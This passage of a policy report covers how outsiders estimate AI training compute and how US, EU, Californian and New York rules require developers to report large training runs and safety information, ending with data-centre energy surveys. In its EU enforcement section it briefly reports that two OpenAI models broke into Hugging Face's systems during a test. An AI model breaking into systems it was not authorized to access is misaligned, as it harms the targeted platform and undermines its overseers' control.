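| 30% | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
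| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

At 40 percent utilization, whether the run crosses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends only on the number format, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the format can't tell. If the developer also published the numbers of parameters and tokens, the outsider could use the model-based formula, which doesn't require the format.

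Even the peak speed can be uncertain. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has the same peak speed as the H100. But they use only 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations per second for it. With that number, the example at 40 percent comes to 9.4 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

The H100-equivalent is based on a chip's speed at 8-bit precision. A developer that trains at 16 bits therefore needs about twice as long to perform a given amount of computation as you would calculate from its H100-equivalents, assuming the same utilization.

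### What developers still disclose

Developers used to publish enough for these calculations. In 2020 OpenAI wrote that it had trained an image model, iGPT-L, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of running 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. Epoch AI used that figure to estimate the training compute at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and had to assume only the number format and the utilization. In 2023 OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

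Outsiders have had to rely on leaks for GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* repeats a report that OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the chips averaged about a third of the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the leak.

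Other developers also began disclosing less, at different times. Meta published the details of Llama 3.1 in 2024 but released no technical report for its next flagship, Llama 4, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed a training run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no such figure for its 2025 model.

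The system cards that accompany new models describe their abilities and safety tests at length but can include very little about training. In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. This description contains no number that an analyst could use in either formula. The card does state that the two products share weights (their parameter values), so anyone counting training runs should count them once.

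OpenAI has published somewhat more about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for the European Union, covers the types and quantities of training data and states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one. The quantity of data helps in estimating the size of the training run only if the number of parameters is also known. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, the company also said that it trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas.

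That number alone allows a rough estimate of the run's size. If the chips were Blackwells, which are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, a cluster of 100,000 running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. A month would give 2.6 × 10^26, and four months at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed would give 2 × 10^27. The size of the run is therefore uncertain by a factor of about eight, but it is very likely above the threshold, unless only a small part of the cluster worked on it at any one time.

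Environmental disclosures can also help in estimating training compute. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. If each kilowatt-hour produced 0.4 kilograms of emissions and each chip drew 700 watts, the rated power of an H100, training took about 7 million chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, that is about 10^25 FLOP. If Meta's figure also includes power used by the rest of each server, the result is closer to 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

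### Two audits of disclosure

*AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest check on what developers disclose. It examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models, which anyone can download. The researchers' software searched each model's description, and its research paper and code where these existed, for signs of which chips were used to train it. A language model judged the cases where the signs were weak.

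The audit found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, and no sign of any chip for more than 40 percent. The true rate of disclosure may be lower, because the software treats any mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as strong evidence, and developers may mention CUDA only to help users run the model. The audit also looked only for the make of chip, which can't be used to estimate the size of a training run without the number of chips and the training time.

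Popular downloads are also mostly not the models that governments worry about. A better source on the models they do worry about is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment of large developers by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89 percent of the time.

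Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the compute used for the final training run and for development as a whole, the training time, the hardware, its provider, how the company divides compute among its teams, and the energy, carbon and water involved. The average score was 26 percent:

| Compute indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 of 9 | DeepSeek |
| 2 of 9 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
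| 1 of 9 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 of 9 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. The companies with one point earned it by naming their compute provider, which reveals little when the company is Amazon or Google. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

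Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score across its 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This exaggerates the decline, because the researchers replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter, and added companies that scored badly. Participation is easier to compare. In 2024, 74 percent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30 percent did in 2025.

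IBM's perfect score shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing the same, because IBM isn't competing to train the largest model.

### Estimating what developers don't disclose

In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It took the figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of them, Inflection-2. It rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It named 22 more models that it thought had used less than 10^25 FLOP, but it couldn't rule out that they had reached that level.

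When a developer discloses only the cost of a training run, analysts can use it to estimate the compute. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu use, $30 million buys 10 to 20 million hours on H100s. At 40 percent utilization and 16-bit precision, that is 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, mainly because "a few tens of millions" is vague.

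If there is no such hint, analysts can estimate training compute from test scores. Models trained with more compute generally do better on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI uses models whose training compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to score for each benchmark. For a model of unknown size, it finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median.

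Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models whose training compute is known and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The error may be larger for models whose compute is secret. The test could only include models with known compute, so it doesn't measure how well the curves fit the largest closed models.

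A small difference in score also corresponds to a large difference in compute. Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, rise by only about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A score that is 3.6 points too high therefore doubles the compute estimate. A model's score can vary by much more than that. Ríos and colleagues cite tests in which GLM-4.6 scored anywhere from roughly 0 to 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, depending on which company hosted it. Averaging over many benchmarks helps, but not if the same faulty setup lowers all the scores.

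Two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute, for example, fall on opposite sides of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits the model with ten times as much pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) as GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, or twice the threshold.

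The method does not work at all for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This raises their scores, so the curves would overestimate their training compute. Epoch AI gave no number for OpenAI's o1 and o3, and judged only that they had probably passed 10^25, because OpenAI had enough chips and had probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

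Epoch AI's database has three grades of confidence for its estimates of training compute. In the highest, it expects the true value to be within a factor of 3 of the estimate 90 percent of the time. In the middle grade the factor is 10, and in the lowest, "speculative", it is 31. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is speculative. That grade implies a range from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, though Epoch AI's notes on the model suggest a much narrower one, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Even the narrower range includes 10^26, so a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied.

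The public record may also be missing the largest recent runs. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The compute used to train leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, but it is at least as likely that developers trained larger models and didn't say so.

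### What a single training figure leaves out

Published estimates normally cover the final training run, which produces the released model, but not the experiments, data generation and training of unreleased models that come before it. Denain and Wu estimated what share of research and development (R&D) compute spending goes to final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, they took total R&D compute spending from documents the companies published when they listed their shares. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the training compute of the released models.

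| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Still, at all three companies, most R&D compute spending went on work other than the runs a threshold usually counts. Writer is an exception. It told the Transparency Index that about $6 million of its model's $7 to $8 million cost went on compute and around $1.5 million on R&D.

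The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. In this stage, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An estimate that ignored the later stages would have been only about 1 percent too low. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning quickly.

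Neither formula works well for this stage. Much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which takes two operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and developers seldom publish how many attempts there were. The chips also run far below their usual utilization. Even specialists are unsure how far below, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. An analyst who assumes 40 percent when actual utilization is 10 percent will overestimate the stage's computation fourfold.

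It is also unclear what to count when one model helps to train another, as when a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Including it could put a small model over a threshold because of a run a year earlier, but leaving it out could let a developer use much of the compute to train a large model that it never releases and report only the small one. The large model may also belong to a competitor. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

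Finally, the training figure excludes the compute a model uses when people run it. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it needs about 100 times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute is the same.

### Is training compute still a useful measure?

Critics of compute thresholds can point to GPT-5, which Epoch AI believes used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet which was better at many useful tasks, including coding. New reinforcement learning methods had made it possible to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. GPT-4.5 had already disappointed. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

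Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4's compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so those models each used less than 6.3 × 10^25. If these estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the leading models of that period. This is a more serious problem than occasionally covering a large, inefficient model, because the rule is meant to catch dangerous models, and covering a harmless one only creates some unnecessary paperwork.

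Defenders of the measure reply that it was never supposed to measure danger directly, and that no other measure is available as early and as easy for a third party to check. Compute is correlated with ability, as the benchmark curves show, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Tests of what a model can do are much better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. A cloud company can also check a compute figure against its own records without seeing the model.

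Training compute is a good basis for deciding which developers to question, but a poor one for deciding which models are safe. Missing a model matters less if the developer is already under scrutiny because of its other runs or its total R&D compute. OpenAI, for example, would hardly have escaped notice in 2025 just because GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. The measure is weakest for a small company that builds a capable model using borrowed methods and the outputs of another company's model, because it may have no large runs.

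Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and noted that regulators would have to cope with the growing number or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would miss more of the efficient models, but lowering it enough to catch them would also cover many ordinary ones.

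## Laws that make developers report large training runs

Outsiders often can't tell whether a training run has passed 10^26 FLOP, but the developer can, usually before the run starts. A government can therefore require developers to report their own runs. The United States tried this in 2023 and dropped the requirement in 2025, and the European Union now has a similar one in force. California and New York also have laws with a compute threshold, but the threshold determines which developers must publish safety information, and neither state's law requires developers to report their training runs.

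### The US order of 2023 and the proposal of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful general models report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether industry can supply the national defense.

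On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs US export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. According to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the bureau wanted to learn about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies.

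In September the bureau proposed a permanent system (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and any cluster with both a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

About 101,000 H100s can reach 10^20 operations per second at their 16-bit speed, but only about 50,500 are needed at their 8-bit speed. The proposal names no number format, and since some developers now train at 8 bits, a cautious company would have used the lower number. With Blackwell chips, that number would be around 20,000. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's Aiken site, such a cluster needs only about 44 megawatts of IT power. Analysts struggle to find sites that small in satellite images, so the reports would probably have covered some clusters that analysts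 miss.

The two thresholds complement each other. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. A smaller cluster would take longer, but the developer would still have had to report the run. The order had counted only machines in a single data center. The proposal closed that gap by treating machines as one cluster if fast links connected them, directly or through other machines, so a company couldn't avoid reporting simply by spreading its chips over neighboring buildings.

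Companies had to notify the bureau by email four times a year, and had to include anything planned for the following six months. The bureau would then send questions, which companies had to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

That schedule would have given months of warning of most large runs, but not all. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^26-operation run in about two weeks. A developer that decided on such a run in late January could have finished it before the next notification was due on April 15.

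The wording left another gap because the threshold applied to each training run separately, and the bureau defined "training run" as any process by which a model learns from data. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold. This mattered little in 2024, when pre-training took nearly all the compute, but it would matter now.

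### Burden and secrecy

The bureau estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to file, each would spend about 330 hours, or a sixth of a full-time employee's working year. This workload is a weak objection to requiring reports from companies that spend billions of dollars on chips.

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to any use of compute thresholds. Others wanted the bureau to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS rule for establishment of reporting requirements* called for companies to disclose unforeseen behavior by their systems within a week of discovering it. The think tank IAPS, in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggested a voluntary reporting channel for employees and third parties. Such a channel would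 help the bureau learn about hidden training runs, which companies are unlikely to report in their quarterly emails and which the proposal did not otherwise address.

Leaked trade secrets are a more serious concern than paperwork. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what they collect unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. The ban protects companies from disclosure to competitors, but not from a spy who gets into the bureau's files.

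It also means the public learned almost nothing from the survey. The department appears to have released no results, not even the number of companies that answered. More than seven months after the survey went out, the department wrote in its proposal that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Either the answers left the bureau very unsure of the number, or it kept the range wide to keep them confidential.

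President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The proposal had not become a final rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and there is no sign that the department finished it afterwards. The powers come from the Defense Production Act, not from the order, so a later president could send out another survey without waiting for Congress as long as that law remains in force.

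### What the EU requires at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this could cause large-scale harm, which the law calls "systemic risk". The company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name must notify the European Commission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* sets the deadline at two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the company learns that it will.

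The second half of that rule matters more than the first. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its 8-bit speed passes 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours. If a provider could wait until then and take another two weeks to report the run, it might pass 10^26 before the Commission heard of it. Providers normally plan their compute in advance, so they should usually notify the Commission before training starts or soon after.

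The notification must include an estimate of the compute and explain how the provider calculated it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what to count, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the estimate must be accurate to within 30 percent. A run of 10^25 FLOP could therefore be reported as anything from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25. Outsiders' estimates are far less precise. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of three even in the estimates it is most confident about.

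The guidelines add up the compute from all training that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by treating reinforcement learning as a separate run. They also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data the provider later discards. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 5 trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model, that adds 10^24 FLOP to the smaller model's total, a tenth of the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model apparently doesn't count. Failed experiments don't count either, so the Commission won't learn a company's total research compute from these notifications.

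A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP. The company may not know the original figure, because many developers keep their compute secret. The guidelines then allow it to use a third of the legal threshold instead.

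A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue otherwise, for example by submitting benchmark results, but has to meet the obligations while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, so the EU rule suits efficient models like GPT-5 better than a fixed cutoff would.

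Designation also partly answers the objection that thresholds become outdated. Epoch AI had already counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, so the threshold no longer covers only a handful of developers. The European Commission can change it without a new law. Raising it would reduce the number of notifications, and the Commission could still designate individual efficient models that fell below the new threshold.

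### Models trained abroad or kept in-house

Most of the developers that the EU wants information from are American or Chinese. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the law covers them if they put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The EU can fine them a share of their worldwide revenue, so those with European customers have a strong reason to comply.

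The EU AI Act has much less power over developers that keep their models off the EU market. If a developer explicitly excludes EU use and another company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the legal duties. The new provider may not know how much compute the training used.

A developer that never intends to release a model could argue that it has nothing to notify under the AI Act. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines define a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The 2024 US proposal had no such exception, though it covered only US companies and people in the United States.

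### What the EU rules have produced

The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. Those models include Grok 4, which had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list or said how many notifications it has received. Other training details, including total FLOP, training time and energy use, go in technical documentation that the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) can request but the public can't.

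The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked about security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

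None of the published descriptions of the AI Office's first requests for information mentions a question about training compute. But there is indirect evidence that the office knows which developers have crossed the threshold. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. To send those questions, the office must have had at least a working list of such providers.

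More than 30 companies are missing summaries, which suggests that many developers ignored the rules while there was no penalty. Existing summaries, such as OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, cover training data but give no compute figure.

If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. This is a change from May 2026, when the Commission was still negotiating for access. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered it GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. However, testing a model shows what it can do and only very roughly how much compute went into it. The office would need training logs or billing records to check a compute figure.

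Undeclared runs are even harder to verify. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research service, examines how to verify both declared and undeclared runs and finds difficulties with each. The law lets the Commission designate a model even if no one has notified it, but it must first find the model. Benchmark scores and counts of a developer's chips are too imprecise to prove that a run crossed the threshold, but they are good enough to prompt a formal question.

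The Commission's access to other information hasn't been reassuring. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. This was a safety incident rather than an unreported training run, and it happened just before enforcement began. The office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best chance of hearing about a hidden run.

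### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report in which they summarize their risk assessments and state whether outsiders took part.

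SB 53 doesn't require developers to state how much compute they used, or to tell anyone that a training run has started. A report published under the law might suggest that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but this inference is unreliable because companies also publish such reports for smaller models.

SB 53 goes further than the EU's rules on models that a company does not release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. All developers above the compute threshold must also report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers can black out trade secrets in what they publish, but they must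 explain why and keep the full text for five years.

So far the visible results are the companies' own documents, which at least give outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading. The emergency office's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, and the law allows it to contain only anonymized, combined information.

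New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has not produced any information yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, who must file statements there identifying themselves and their owners. This comes closer to a register of developers than anything in SB 53, but it covers companies rather than training runs.

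The version that New York's legislature first passed was based on spending instead of revenue, and covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $105 to $210 million in 16-bit arithmetic and about $53 to $105 million in 8-bit. A spending test therefore excludes more large runs as computing gets cheaper. A revenue test avoids this problem, but it gives lighter duties to a well-funded start-up with few sales, even if its training runs are as large as Google's.

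California's process for updating an outdated threshold is slower than the EU's. A state department must review the law's definitions each year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them.

| | US proposal of 2024 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | Abandoned | In force, with fines since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 2027 |
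| Trigger | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | 10^25 FLOP in total, or designation | 10^26 operations in total; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in California |
| Timing | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold, so usually before or during training | After training, at release; internal-use summaries every three months | After training, at release |
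| Recipient | Commerce Department | European Commission | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; Department of Financial Services |
| Compute figure required | On request | Yes, with method | No | No |
| Confidentiality | Publication generally forbidden | Notification confidential; list of models public | Redactions allowed; reports to the state exempt from disclosure | Redactions allowed |
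| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Power to verify | Inspection of records and premises | Document requests and model evaluations | No inspections; attorney general can sue | Oversight office; attorney general can sue |

The American proposal had the smallest fine but the strongest inspection powers, because the Defense Production Act lets officials examine a company's books and premises. However, the bureau planned to rely on written questions, and there is no public record that it ever inspected a training run.

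### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government now relies on voluntary cooperation. Under President Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities, rather than a compute threshold, to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".

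A test like this can catch a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but only if the developer brings the finished model to the government. It doesn't give officials a list of large training runs or clusters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require licensing or approval, and the order's text rules out reading it as authority to require either.

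The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. A policy framework in March 2026 recommended that Congress adopt a unified federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. Congress has been reluctant to do so before; in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

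The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and provide information about their systems on request. Developers that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

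## Official surveys and registers of data centers

Energy authorities question many more companies than AI regulators do, because every large data center needs electricity, whatever it computes. The EU has collected annual reports from data centers since 2024, and the United States plans a national survey for 2027. Both are meant to measure energy use, but they cover the buildings that house nearly all AI chips. Malaysia wants to go further and ask data centers how many chips they import.

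### The EU's energy database

In 2023 the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive and introduced what the European Commission calls mandatory public reporting for data centers with a power demand above 500 kilowatts. This threshold is very low for AI. 500 kilowatts would run about 570 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for Meta's Aiken site. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these chips would need about seven years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 8-bit arithmetic, or 14 years in 16-bit.

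Operators first had to report by September 15, 2024, according to a guide by EUDCA, the European data center association. The deadline is now May 15 each year, and the reports generally cover the previous calendar year. The EU uses them to calculate four indicators. One is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. The others measure water use, the reuse of waste heat and the share of renewable energy.

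Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* reports that only a minority of operators complied with the requirement and that reliable data remain scarce. A low reporting threshold is of little use if the largest sites are among those that don't report.

The public currently sees only totals and averages, on a European Commission dashboard. The EU's database is due to issue a public label for each data center by August 15, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026), though the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still object. National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that the labels will show selected indicators with a grade for each. Grades for PUE range from A (1.15 or less) to G (above 1.9).

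A published PUE would give analysts who work from satellite images and permits a measured annual average of the ratio between a facility's total power and its IT power, so they would not have to assume a standard ratio. If a facility draws 100 megawatts, its computers use 87 megawatts at a PUE of 1.15 and 71 megawatts at a PUE of 1.4.

But even perfect energy data wouldn't show how many AI chips a site has. Suppose a data center reports that its computers used 87,600 megawatt-hours in a year, an average of 10 megawatts. If it has the same equipment as Aiken and ran at full power all year, it has about 11,400 H100-equivalents. With the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes at Huawei's Horinger site, it has about 4,800. If it hosts email and bank records, it may have none. The average also doesn't show how much capacity was idle. If the equipment at the Aiken-like site drew only 60 percent of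 its full power on average, the site would have 19,000 H100-equivalents.

### The planned US survey

The US government doesn't yet measure how much electricity data centers use. Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* explains that federal surveys of electricity sales sort customers into groups such as residential, commercial and industrial. The surveys therefore count data centers together with offices or factories.

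Researchers have tried to fill the gap with estimates. A Harvard-led study that Grist describes located 403 very large data centers and estimated that they use 82 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of US electricity. The 142 sites in Virginia used an estimated 15 percent of the electricity sold in the state. Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimates that data centers bought 28 percent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. Dominion's percentage covers only its own sales, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the study also left out smaller data centers and any that the researchers couldn't verify.

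*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) instead combines data on planned shipments of IT equipment with models of how much electricity each device uses. It estimates that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity in 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 percent. A survey would give such models a measured starting point, though it couldn't settle what companies will buy by 2030.

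The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, has tried a similar survey before. In 2024 it used emergency authority to question cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also draw a lot of power. Kearney reports for Reuters that EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive.

EIA has been more cautious this time, starting with three pilot studies in March 2026 (EIA, 2026). It used online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in and around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that it was running the pilots under a general clearance that allows only voluntary surveys. The questions covered electricity consumption, on-site power generation, floor area, cooling and "server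 metrics", but each company received only some of them. EIA planned a second round in at least three more states by the end of September.

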